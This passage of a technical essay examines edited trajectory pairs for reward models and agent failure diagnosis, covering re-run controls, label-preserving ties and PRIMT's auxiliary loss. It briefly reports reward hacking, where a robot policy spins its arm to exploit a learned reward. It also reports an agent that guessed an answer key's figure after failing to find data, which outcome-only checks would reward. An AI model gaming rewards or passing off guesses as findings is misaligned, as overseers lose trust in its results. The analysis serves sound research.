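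We can roughly estimate how many of CSO's 671 pairs are due to luck. If the 4,126 pairs without outcome checks correspond to the branches that CSO tested, about 16 per cent of branches succeeded. If the policy would also have succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time after its original action, as Magentic-One did on GAIA, luck would account for about a sixth of the 671 pairs. At MrlX's rate of 9.5 per cent, it would account for nearly three-fifths.

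### Re-running the original action as a control

To separate luck from the effect of the edit, we can re-run the original action as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this a paired placebo. They restore the run to just before step $t$, try the replacement action $a'$ and the original action $a_t$ five times each, and subtract:

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

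Here $Y_j$ is 1 if re-run $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Li and colleagues re-run each alternative once but describe no re-runs from the original action, which has one recorded failure. "Verified" therefore means that the policy can succeed after the alternative, which is weaker than showing that the alternative caused the success.

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails, and asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs by changing one action. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds but got the required email wrong. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five re-runs, compared with one in five with the original email. That is good evidence that the email mattered. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent failed all five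 re-runs after this change but succeeded in three of five with the original refund, so the change made matters worse. A harmless edit at step 42, re-run only once, would have had about a 60 per cent chance of looking like a repair.

The control has to start from the same step as the edit. While selecting failed runs, Canale and Soulis re-ran each one from its first irreversible action, and the agents recovered only 3.5 per cent of the time. The agents recovered 27.7 per cent of the time when re-run from random steps in the same runs. A single recovery rate for a whole run would therefore be misleading at many of its steps.

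It also helps to start from failures that recur. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, then dropped any that recovered in more than 20 per cent of re-runs. With a stronger agent that passed 92 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt, only three failures recurred, and each of those recovered in at least 60 per cent of re-runs. This is a concern for CSO's later rounds because, as a policy improves, more of its remaining failures may be due to chance, and CSO would find more false repairs.

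A control need not take much compute. CSO could re-run each successful alternative four more times and the original action five times, then keep the pair only if the alternative succeeds in at least four of its five runs and the original in at most one of its five. The table compares this rule with a single re-run.

| Success rate after original action, and after alternative | Kept after one re-run | Kept with the control |
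|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% (the edit does nothing) | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10%, 90% (the edit matters) | 90% | 78% |

CSO used 27 million more tokens than Step-DPO. If all of these went to re-running the 4,126 branches, each branch took about 6,500 tokens. Nine extra re-runs for each of the 671 surviving branches would then add about 40 million tokens, bringing the total close to ETO's. Alternatives at the same step can share the re-runs of the original action, which would reduce the total.

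False repairs probably do less harm in training than in diagnosis. If the expert's action is usually better than the policy's, the preferred action in a pair that passed by luck is often still the better one. Even the 4,126 unchecked pairs raised the score from 35.9 to 43.6 per cent. In diagnosis, however, a pair is meant to show that one step decided the outcome, so a lucky success makes the label wrong.

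### Restarts can blame the wrong step

As with AgenTracer, a lucky re-run can also put the blame on too early a step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) traces this to the restart, which gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Shah has the agent make each decision again many times, without any correction, and measures how often the outcome improves. The cause is the latest step at which repeating the decision still makes a clear difference. If our refund agent picks the wrong amount half the time, choosing again at any of steps 1 to 4 rescues the run half the time, but choosing a new email at step 5 never does, so the amount at step 4 is the cause. The rule found the right step when Shah tested it on an artificial three-step model with a known cause.

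The procedure measures something different from Canale and Soulis's placebo. Redrawing the amount shows how much the outcome depends on that decision, while repeating the 400-dollar refund shows how often the run succeeds despite it. We need the second measurement when the 400-dollar refund is the rejected half of a preference pair.

Corrupting a successful run also needs a control, perhaps more urgently than repairing a failed one. When Huang and colleagues resumed successful Magentic-One runs on GAIA without changing anything, only 36.7 per cent succeeded again. In such a system, a method like AgenTracer, which corrupts one step and attributes the resulting failure to it, would often attribute failure to a harmless change.

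### A real outcome, but a short minimal pair

Re-running the agent after an edit produces the edit's real consequences, which PRIMT's edited robot runs lack. But the original and edited runs soon have little in common. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and re-ran it. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28 per cent of the time, and the word overlap between the pages they had reached was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

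If we trained a reward model on the whole failed and repaired runs, many differences between them could explain the label, as in our first refund comparison. Only the two actions at the branch form a minimal pair, because they share the same history. CSO therefore trains on those two actions alone and uses the rest of the repaired run only to check the outcome.

Even those two actions may differ in more than one way. In CSO, an action can include reasoning as well as a tool call, so the expert's action might include a plan for the rest of the task. If the expert writes "refund 40 dollars, then confirm the amount by email", the policy may succeed because it follows the plan. Canale and Soulis prevent this by removing free-text explanations from the replacement action before it runs. CSO also does not select for small edits, so the expert may rewrite an action that needed only one number changed.

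In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) propose three corrections for each step of a failed run, keep those that lead to success, and select the smallest edit, which they measure by how many words stay in the same positions as in the original. By this measure, changing a number in place is a small edit, but inserting one word at the start counts as a large one because it shifts every later word.

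CausalFlow produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent. It re-executed the code for programming tasks, but for mathematics, web search and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. By our count, 354 of the 555 repairs depend on such predictions. CausalFlow also keeps a step if any of three corrections works, so a step could be kept by luck, as in CSO.

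### Other ways to choose the branch

A better action can also come from another run instead of an expert model. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes TriGRPO, which looks for a successful run that passed through the same state as the current one but took a different action there. It keeps the current run's history, inserts that action, and continues a new branch from it. This method doesn't need an expert model, but it does need at least one successful run and a reliable way to tell that two states match.

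*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) also compares branches from a shared state, labelled by outcome. It trains the agent towards several successful branches at once so that it keeps alternative strategies. In the refund task, checking the order first and reading the policy first can both work, and a pair that happened to favour one sequence would teach the agent a baseless preference.

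We can also change what the agent sees instead of what it does. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes replaying a search agent's run with one of ten documents removed at one step and everything before that step held fixed. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document. This attribution is justified only if a replay with all ten documents would repeat the recorded run, so this kind of edit needs the same control.

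Some failures need more than one edit. In *VERSE* (2026), correcting one step turned 50.3 per cent of 298 failed runs into successes on replay, and allowing up to five edits raised this to 67.1 per cent. CSO would miss many of the runs repaired by the extra edits if the policy repeated its second mistake after every branch.

### What a re-run requires

The environment must return to the state just before the edit. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action in their simulated office and check that each response matches the original exactly. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restart the agent and feed it the recorded model and tool responses until it reaches the edit. The earlier tool calls don't run again, so a refund issued before the edit wouldn't be issued twice. But replaying the responses restores only what the agent has read, so the payment system and anything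 else outside the agent still need a separate reset.

Restoring a failed run exactly doesn't guarantee that it will fail the same way again. Luan and colleagues restored 536 failed runs and resumed them with the language model at its least random setting. The same failure recurred 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they restarted the whole task. In one case, Wikipedia had served the original request but rejected the replayed one. CSO's agents also search the live web, so a branch may succeed because the search results have changed. Re-running the original action at about the same time would reveal such a change.

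The outcome must also be checkable. Li and colleagues have a language model compare the agent's answer with a known correct one. It is similarly easy to check whether a refund went to the right order, but there is no known correct answer for whether an email is friendly enough, so that label would again come from a judge.

Checking final answers against an answer key can still reward a bad run. Luan and colleagues asked agents how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In one system, the original run and all three attempted repairs failed to find the weather records. In one of the repairs, the system still gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but admitted that it had relied on general historical patterns. A method based only on outcomes would rank this guess above an honest report that the data were missing.

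Finally, the re-run's actions must not have lasting effects, because everything after the edit happens live. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated tools instead. For the refund agent, we would need a test account and a simulated customer, and the pairs would be only as reliable as that customer's replies.

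## Adding edits that should leave the label unchanged

When every edited run is the loser, as in PRIMT, a reward model can learn to penalise traces of editing instead of the mistake, and we may miss some of these traces when we inspect the edits. A label-preserving edit, which should not change the preference, leaves the same traces without making the run worse. It can therefore show whether the model relies on them and help correct that reliance.

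### Traces of editing

Suppose run A records its refund as "40.00" and A′ records "400". The two runs differ in the amount and in whether it includes decimals. A reward model that deducts 2 points for missing decimals predicts the label with probability 0.88, and so does one that deducts 2 points for the wrong amount.

To separate them, we make a third version, A″, which changes "40.00" to "40" and nothing else. The payment is the same, so we label A and A″ as a tie. For a tie, the Bradley-Terry loss and its gradient are

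$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{tie}}}{\partial \Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both runs have the same score. The model that penalises missing decimals has a gap of 2 points and a loss of 1.13, so training shrinks the gap. The model that scores the amount already gives both runs the same total and doesn't need to change.

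We can also use these edits to test whether the reward model penalises editing itself. We ask the editor that wrote the losing versions to make harmless changes to runs that weren't in the reward model's training data, then count how often the original scores higher. If traces of editing don't affect the score, this should happen about half the time. With 200 runs, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a share above 57 per cent is a warning sign. We can also compare the average drop in score with the drop after harmful edits. If harmless edits lower the score by 0.5 points and harmful ones lower it by 2, up to a quarter of the model's apparent sensitivity to mistakes may be sensitivity to editing.

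Human editors leave traces too. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A BERT language model trained to distinguish the original reviews from the revised ones was right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The traces probably did little harm, because the workers revised equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so knowing whether a review had been edited was almost no help in predicting its sentiment.

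We can do something similar with trajectories by combining spoiled successes, where the edited run is rejected, with repaired failures, where it is preferred. But the two kinds of edit may leave different traces. In CSO's main set-up, for example, the preferred action always comes from Claude and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so Claude's writing style predicts the label. It would still do so if we added runs spoiled by another editor.

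### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

Reward models can rely on misleading features even when their training data contains no edits. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards. Simulated raters labeled the comparisons using a known true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs (%) | Policy's success with learned reward (%) | Policy's success with true reward (%) |
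|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the reaching task, the failure came from the learned reward rather than from reinforcement learning. The failing policy, which folded up the arm and spun it, earned a learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy moved the joints faster than any run in that data. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input improved the policy drastically. When a feature can't be removed, training on pairs labeled as ties should have a similar effect. Here, each pair would contain runs that reach the target equally well at different joint speeds.

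The feeding task had a different problem. Nearly every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a shorter distance. A spoon behind the person's head then scored higher than one at the mouth. Removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the spoon's position does matter. Fixing this would require a label-reversing edit that moves the spoon past the mouth.

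Some failures can't be fixed with either kind of edit. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's input, feeding success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Editing the food's position would not help, because the model's input contains no information about the food.

Accuracy on held-out pairs does not reliably reveal these problems. In tests with noisy labels, some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and compares it to what can happen in the game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always on the right may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

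### Crome's ties under an irrelevant question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which combines edits that should change the label with edits that should leave it unchanged, and applies them to language models' answers. The paper divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length or formatting, which only correlate with it. Crome works in four steps.

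1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the causal attributes that matter for the question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse. The rewrite and its original form a pair with a clear winner.
3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, puts them under an unrelated question, and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the added pairs that a reward model trained only on the original data gets wrong or is unsure about.

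Pairing both explanations with an unrelated question addresses unintended changes in an edit. When a language model makes an explanation clearer, it may also make it longer, so training on the new pair rewards length as well as clarity. For an unrelated question, the clearer explanation is no more useful than the original, but it is still longer. Labeling the two a tie therefore teaches the reward model not to reward length, even if nobody has identified length as a problem beforehand.

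Training minimises one loss over all the data:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's (or, for a tie, the difference between the two answers), and $\lambda$ sets how much ties count. Srivastava and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$.

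They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to make reward models more robust. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
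| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mainly from safety questions. On hard chat questions, RRM did better in three of six comparisons across base models and types of reward model. Crome's average lead was larger (5.3 points) for a Gemma-2-9B model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner.

This version also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 transformations in reWordBench, which tests reward models on paraphrases, irrelevant additions and other changes that shouldn't affect the ranking. But its accuracy was 19.8 per cent lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5 per cent lower. Most of Crome's lead on altered text therefore seems to come from better accuracy in general, and only a small part from a smaller drop when the wording changes.

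The ties seem to help, since every version with them beat the version with only label-reversing edits on both benchmarks. Irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, it was better to rewrite the worse answer so that its content matched the better one, keep its original style, and label the two as a tie. Srivastava and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases, but warn that rewriting an answer's style can accidentally change its content.

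The quality of the editor also matters. The lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, replaced Gemini as the editor.

### What changes for trajectories

Crome's irrelevant-question method doesn't transfer directly to agent trajectories, because actions have consequences whatever the task was. Suppose we pair runs A and A′ with the unrelated instruction "change the delivery address". Both runs fail at the task, but A′ gives away ten times as much money as A. A tie label would teach the reward model to ignore that difference. The method is safer for runs that only look things up, or for robot motions that don't disturb anything. It also requires a reward model that takes the instruction as an input, which many models trained for a single robot task do not.

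Ties between whole runs also constrain single steps only weakly. If two runs differ in five places, a tie requires only that the five differences in score add up to zero, so an unjustified bonus for one step can cancel an unjustified penalty for another. If a run is tied with a copy that changes one step, that single difference must be zero.

Edits whose effects spread are also a problem. Srivastava and colleagues support Crome with a theoretical result in which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so going from 100 attributes to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The result assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't alter the spurious ones, but in a trajectory it often does. If we re-run the refund agent after changing 40 dollars to 400, a request for a manager's approval may appear in the log. The request would then appear alongside wrong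 amounts in the edited pairs, and the reward model might penalise it even when the customer really is owed 400 dollars.

We can make harmless edits directly instead, provided that we know why the label should hold.

| Harmless edit | Why the label should hold | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Write "40.00" as "40" | The payment is the same | The payment system rejects the format |
| Read the policy before finding the order | Neither step uses the other's result | The order determines which policy applies |
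| Move an unused object on a robot's table | The arm never goes near it | The object now blocks the arm |

An edit can be irrelevant to the main mistake and still affect which run is better. Customers may prefer friendly emails, for example, so labeling a friendly run and a curt one as a tie could be wrong. A better option is to change both runs in an existing pair and keep the old winner. If we exchange the emails in runs A and B, run A has the right refund and a curt email, and run B has the wrong refund and a friendly one. Run A should still win. The reward model that scores only friendliness gives this correct label a probability of 0.12, so the gradient has a magnitude of 0.88, compared with 0.38 for a tie. The new pair also requires a weaker assumption than a tie does, only that the email matters less than 360 dollars.

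### Holding the predicted reward fixed

A program can also search for edits that should leave the label unchanged. *Reward-Preserving Counterfactual State Editing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes CSET, which edits the states in recorded trajectories. CSET is for policies that learn from recorded data with known rewards, not from preferences.

CSET first trains a model to predict the reward. A generator then proposes a slightly different observation for a recorded step, such as the same road with a taxi of another colour. The size of the change must fall within a set range. CSET accepts the edit only if it is plausible and the predicted reward matches the recorded one. It then replaces the original observation with the edited one and leaves the rest of the recording unchanged, so it never has to predict what would happen next.

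On simulated walking, maze navigation and recommendation tasks, CSET consistently outperformed other methods that use a transformer to predict actions from past states, past actions and the return still to be earned. When the researchers added misleading features whose pattern no longer held at test time, some competing methods lost more than half their performance, while CSET stayed close to its original level. CSET also trains the transformer's attention to focus on the likely causes of each action, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

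Using CSET's gate for preference learning would be risky. We would have no recorded rewards, so the gate would depend on a reward model learned from the same preferences we are trying to clarify. If that model rewarded friendliness, the gate would reject an edit that made an email curt, because the predicted reward would fall. It could also accept an edit to the refund amount as harmless. The gate would then block edits that could correct the model and accept ones that reinforce its mistake.

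The reward can also stay the same while the right action changes. If an obstacle moves from a robot's left to its right, the reward at that moment may not change, but the robot should now turn the other way. An edit for policy training therefore has to preserve the right action as well as the reward.

### Asking for the reason instead

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask raters for a short reason, such as "because it avoids collisions", and use it to guide the reward model. Their method, ReCouPLe, changes no trajectories.

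A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $z$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable network turns each run into a vector $\phi$, and the run's reward is $\phi^\top z$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

This method splits the reward into a part along the stated reason, $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top z$, and a remainder, $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top z$. Training requires $r_\parallel$ alone to predict the preference. The stricter version also penalises any difference in $r_\perp$ between the two runs, which works like a tie label on everything except the stated reason. For example, if the preferred run leads by 1.4 points and 0.8 of those come from $r_\parallel$, training pushes the 0.8 up and the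 other 0.6 towards zero. A looser version only encourages $r_\parallel$ to account for more of the lead than $r_\perp$ does. Both versions also limit $r_\parallel$'s share of the total reward so that $r_\perp$ doesn't shrink to zero.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, and in testing they swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models given camera images still picked the right run.

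| Method | Pick (%) | Push (%) | Place (%) | Pull (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task at a time | 16.7 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary training, four tasks together | 53.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 58.7 |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 80.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |

An accuracy of 5.3 per cent is far worse than guessing, so that model was almost certainly choosing by colour. Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, probably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Much of the remaining gain came simply from having reasons, since they also helped when used only as an extra training signal.

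Results varied more when the models received numerical states instead of images. With two tasks, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on picking from 60 to 82 per cent, but with four tasks, it scored slightly lower on pulling than ordinary training did.

Raters don't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy on picking was 78.3 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for a single-task model without reasons. However, a program generated the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. Real raters may give vague reasons or make them up afterwards.

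ReCouPLe could also complement edited pairs. Someone who changes a refund from 40 dollars to 400 already knows why the new run is worse, so the reason for the preference requires no extra annotation.

### When the edits cover only one cause

Earlier work on edited text shows that making many good edits of the same kind isn't enough. The early results were encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on 1,700 original film reviews, and it scored 80 per cent on other original reviews but only 51 per cent on revised ones. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. After training on both original and revised reviews, it scored 84 per cent on original reviews and 87 per cent on revised ones. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change the genre, so each genre now appeared about equally often with both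 labels and stopped being a useful clue.

Counterfactual edits can also teach a model to ignore real causes of the label that nobody edits. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If a photo caption mentions two children eating pizza, "the two children are drinking something" is false, and so is "the three children are eating something". But if every edit changes only the verb, the number of children appears equally often with both labels, so a model can learn to ignore it.

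Joshi and He proved that this can make training on edited data worse than training without it. In their simplified linear model, this happens whenever the edited causes account for less than about 77 per cent of the total causal signal (measured by squared length). They found the same problem in experiments. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79 per cent on new edits of that kind, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 75 per cent. On edits that added or removed a negation, the first model scored 55 per cent and the second 69 per cent. When they kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more kinds of edit, accuracy on a different dataset improved.

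Edits can also create new shortcuts. Workers often reversed a label by adding "not" or "no", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On a test designed to break this link, accuracy was 49.6 per cent with edited data and 57.5 per cent without it.

The effect should be milder for preference pairs. In text classification, an edited copy gives the unedited words the opposite label, which pushes their weights towards zero. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, unedited steps cancel out, so the pair doesn't change their weights. But learning one cause can still slow the learning of another. Suppose edited pairs have taught the reward model to deduct 4 points for a wrong amount. In an ordinary pair where the losing run has both the wrong amount and the wrong order, the model already predicts the label with probability 0.98. The gradient on the weight for a wrong order is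 then 0.02, down from 0.5 at the start of training. The model can still learn about orders from pairs where only the order is wrong, so we should keep the ordinary pairs and edit some orders too.

Larger edits are another way to add variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings its versions were more useful for training than minimal edits made by people. But when a trajectory is rewritten freely, we can no longer tell which step mattered.

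### Choosing the mix

Joshi and He describe label-preserving edits as a remedy for models that react too much to changes, and label-reversing edits as one for models that react too little. Both problems can occur in the same reward model, so the right mix of edits depends on which features the model gets wrong.

We can estimate how many ties we need from the worst case, in which the reward model can't see the mistake and has only the trace of editing to go on. With $\lambda$ ties for each label-reversing pair, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the reversed label with probability

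$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{2 + \lambda}{2 + 2\lambda}$$

With no ties, this probability approaches 1, so the model comes to rely fully on the trace. One tie per pair reduces it to 0.75, and three reduce it to 0.63. If the model can detect the mistake, one tie per pair is probably plenty, because the model can fit all the labels by basing its scores on the mistake and ignoring the trace.

We can use the same formula to calculate the damage from false ties, which are pairs labeled as ties even though their difference matters. If there is one false tie for every three correct pairs, $\lambda$ is 1/3, and the model assigns the correct winner a probability of 0.88 instead of nearly 1. A few false ties are tolerable, but if they are as common as the correct pairs, the probability falls to 0.75.

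A reasonable starting point is one harmless edit for every harmful one, made by the same editor and, where possible, at the same step. After training, we should test the reward model on new harmless and harmful edits, including some types that weren't in the training data. If the model marks down harmless edits, the training data needs more ties with edits like those. If it misses wrong orders, the data needs more edits to orders, and adding more edits to amounts could make the problem worse. For the refund agent, we may need to edit orders, recipients and amounts about equally often, even if nearly all the mistakes in the logs are wrong amounts.

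## Training a reward model on edited pairs

The simplest way to use edited pairs is to mix them with ordinary comparisons and train on all of them with the same Bradley-Terry loss. PRIMT adds a second loss that accounts for which steps the edit changed. This second loss makes a large difference in PRIMT's published results, which is surprising because it adds almost nothing for the cleanest edits.

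### Why the shared steps cancel

Let $x_t = (s_t, a_t)$ be step $t$ of the preferred run and $x'_t$ the step at the same position in the edited run. If the two runs differ only at step $k$, the difference between their totals is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x'_t)\big] = \hat r(x_k) - \hat r(x'_k)$$

because every other term is zero. Training pushes every step of the preferred run up and every step of the rejected run down by the same amount, so a shared step gets both pushes and they cancel. With run A and its edited version A′, the friendly email gets +0.5 and −0.5 at the start of training. The 40-dollar refund gets only the +0.5, and the 400-dollar refund gets only the −0.5.

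The same holds for the parameters $\theta$ of the network that computes the scores:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = (1-P)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \hat r(x_k) - \nabla_\theta \hat r(x'_k)\big]$$

The scores of other steps can still change because they depend on the same parameters, but only as a side effect of separating the two versions of step $k$. An ordinary pair of 100-step runs would have 200 terms in the bracket, and most of them might be unrelated to the label.

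This concentration is a drawback when the label on an edited pair is wrong, because the whole update then shifts the score of one step in the wrong direction, whereas an ordinary pair would spread the error over many steps.

Small edits can also make the reward too steep. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in each step, and the edit shifts the gripper by 0.05 along one axis. At the start of training, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the weight on that axis and zero for every other weight, as intended. But for the original run to score 2 points higher than the edited one, that weight has to reach 40. Moving the gripper across its full range from 0 to 1 would then change the reward by 40 points. A neural network's reward can be steep near the edited position and flat elsewhere, but the network needs ordinary comparisons to learn where the reward should flatten.

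### PRIMT's auxiliary loss

Wang and colleagues use a mask $H_t$, which is 1 at the steps that the edit changed and 0 at the others. With a star for the preferred run and "cf" for the counterfactual one, their auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t \log\!\big(1 + e^{\hat r(s_t^{\text{cf}}) - \hat r(s_t^{*})}\big)}_{\text{contrast}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1 - H_t)\big(\hat r(s_t^{*}) - \hat r(s_t^{\text{cf}})\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}}$$

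The contrast term is small when the original scores higher than the counterfactual at the edited steps. The consistency term is small when the two runs score alike everywhere else. Training on edited pairs minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{cf}} L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $\lambda_{\text{cf}}$ brings the two parts to a similar size.

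For example, if the reward model gives the edited step 0.6 in the original run and 0.4 in the counterfactual, the contrast term is $\log(1 + e^{-0.2})$, or about 0.598. The term would be 0.693 if the scores were equal and 0.127 if the original score were 2 points higher.

The paper appears to contain two misprints that affect implementation. First, the auxiliary loss scores only states, although PRIMT's reward model otherwise scores states and actions. With the loss as written, if an edit changed only the gripper command at a step, the contrast term would stay at 0.693 and provide no gradient. Second, the two cases in the preference loss are swapped, which would train the model to favour the losing run.

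### With one edited step, the loss only adds weight

Suppose the edit changes a single step and the rest of the counterfactual is an exact copy. The consistency term is then zero, because it compares identical steps. The contrast term has only one entry, and

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = L_{\text{pref}}$$

In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, both losses are 0.598, so the full loss for the pair is $(1 + \lambda_{\text{cf}})\,L_{\text{pref}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{cf}} = 1$, including the pair twice in the data would give the same result. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formulas.

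If the reward model scores each step separately, the auxiliary loss can make a difference in only three ways. It can give edited pairs more weight relative to ordinary ones, combine the scores of several edited steps in some way other than adding them, or constrain the scores of neighbouring steps that the edit changed slightly.

The last of these seems the most useful. PRIMT smooths the steps on either side of an edit, so they are no longer exact copies. Suppose it smooths two steps on each side, and the reward model assigns most of the original's lead to those steps instead of to the mistake. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each step's lead up or down, with $\lambda_{\text{cf}} = 1$ and a mask that marks only the mistake.

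| Step | Lead now | Push from preference loss | Push from auxiliary loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | 0.1 | +0.29 | +0.48 | +0.76 |
| Each of four smoothed steps | 0.2 | +0.29 | −0.40 | −0.11 |

The ordinary loss doesn't distinguish between the five steps. Adding the auxiliary loss shifts credit from the smoothed steps to the mistake. The consistency term in effect treats each smoothed step as a small label-preserving edit, and it also penalizes overly steep rewards.

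But this depends on whether the mask marks the smoothed steps as edited too. If it does, they get a total push of +0.74, almost as much as the mistake, and the loss hardly distinguishes a bad grasp from the motion that leads up to it. The paper defines the mask as marking "edited time steps" but doesn't specify whether these include smoothed steps.

The contrast term also helps when an edit spans several steps and all of them are bad. If the original leads by 1 point at each of five edited steps, its total lead is 5, and the preference loss pushes each step by only 0.007. The contrast term still pushes each one by 0.27, so it keeps working after the preference loss has nearly stopped. Gao and colleagues found that standard training leaves steps with similar rewards at that point.

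A reward model that reads the log so far can score a copied step differently after an edit. Suppose such a model gives the refund 0.6 in run A and 0.4 in A′, and gives the identical email 0.9 in run A and 0.1 in A′. Run A's total is 1 point higher, so the preference loss is only 0.31, but the email accounts for 0.8 of that gap. The consistency term adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the loss and pulls the two email scores together. I expect this term to be more useful here than for a robot, provided the later steps are copies. If we re-ran the agent after the edit, step 5 might be a request for a manager's approval, and the consistency term would then train the model to score two different actions alike.

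### What an inserted delay does

The formula compares the two runs position by position, which causes trouble when an edit changes the timing, as both of PRIMT's published examples do.

Suppose the true reward is 0 until a robot grasps a cube and 1 at every step afterwards. In the original 100-step run, the grasp happens at step 60. The edited run pauses for three steps after step 40, so the grasp happens at step 63 and the last three steps fall off the end. If the mask marks only the pause, a reward model that has learned the true reward exactly has these losses:

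| Positions | Score in original | Score in edited run | Loss that applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–43, the pause | 0 each | 0 each | Contrast | 2.08 |
| 60–62 | 1 each | 0 each | Consistency | 3.00 |
| All others | Equal | Equal | Consistency | 0 |
| Whole run | 41 | 38 | Preference | 0.05 |

With $\lambda_{\text{cf}} = 1$, the total is 5.13. A useless reward model that gives every step the same score has a total of 2.77. Its preference loss is higher, 0.69 instead of 0.05, but it incurs no consistency penalty. The useless model has the lower total for any $\lambda_{\text{cf}}$ above about 0.21, and choosing $\lambda_{\text{cf}}$ to match the sizes of the two losses at the start of training would give 0.33. So the consistency term can penalize a reward model whose scores reflect that the robot has picked up the cube.

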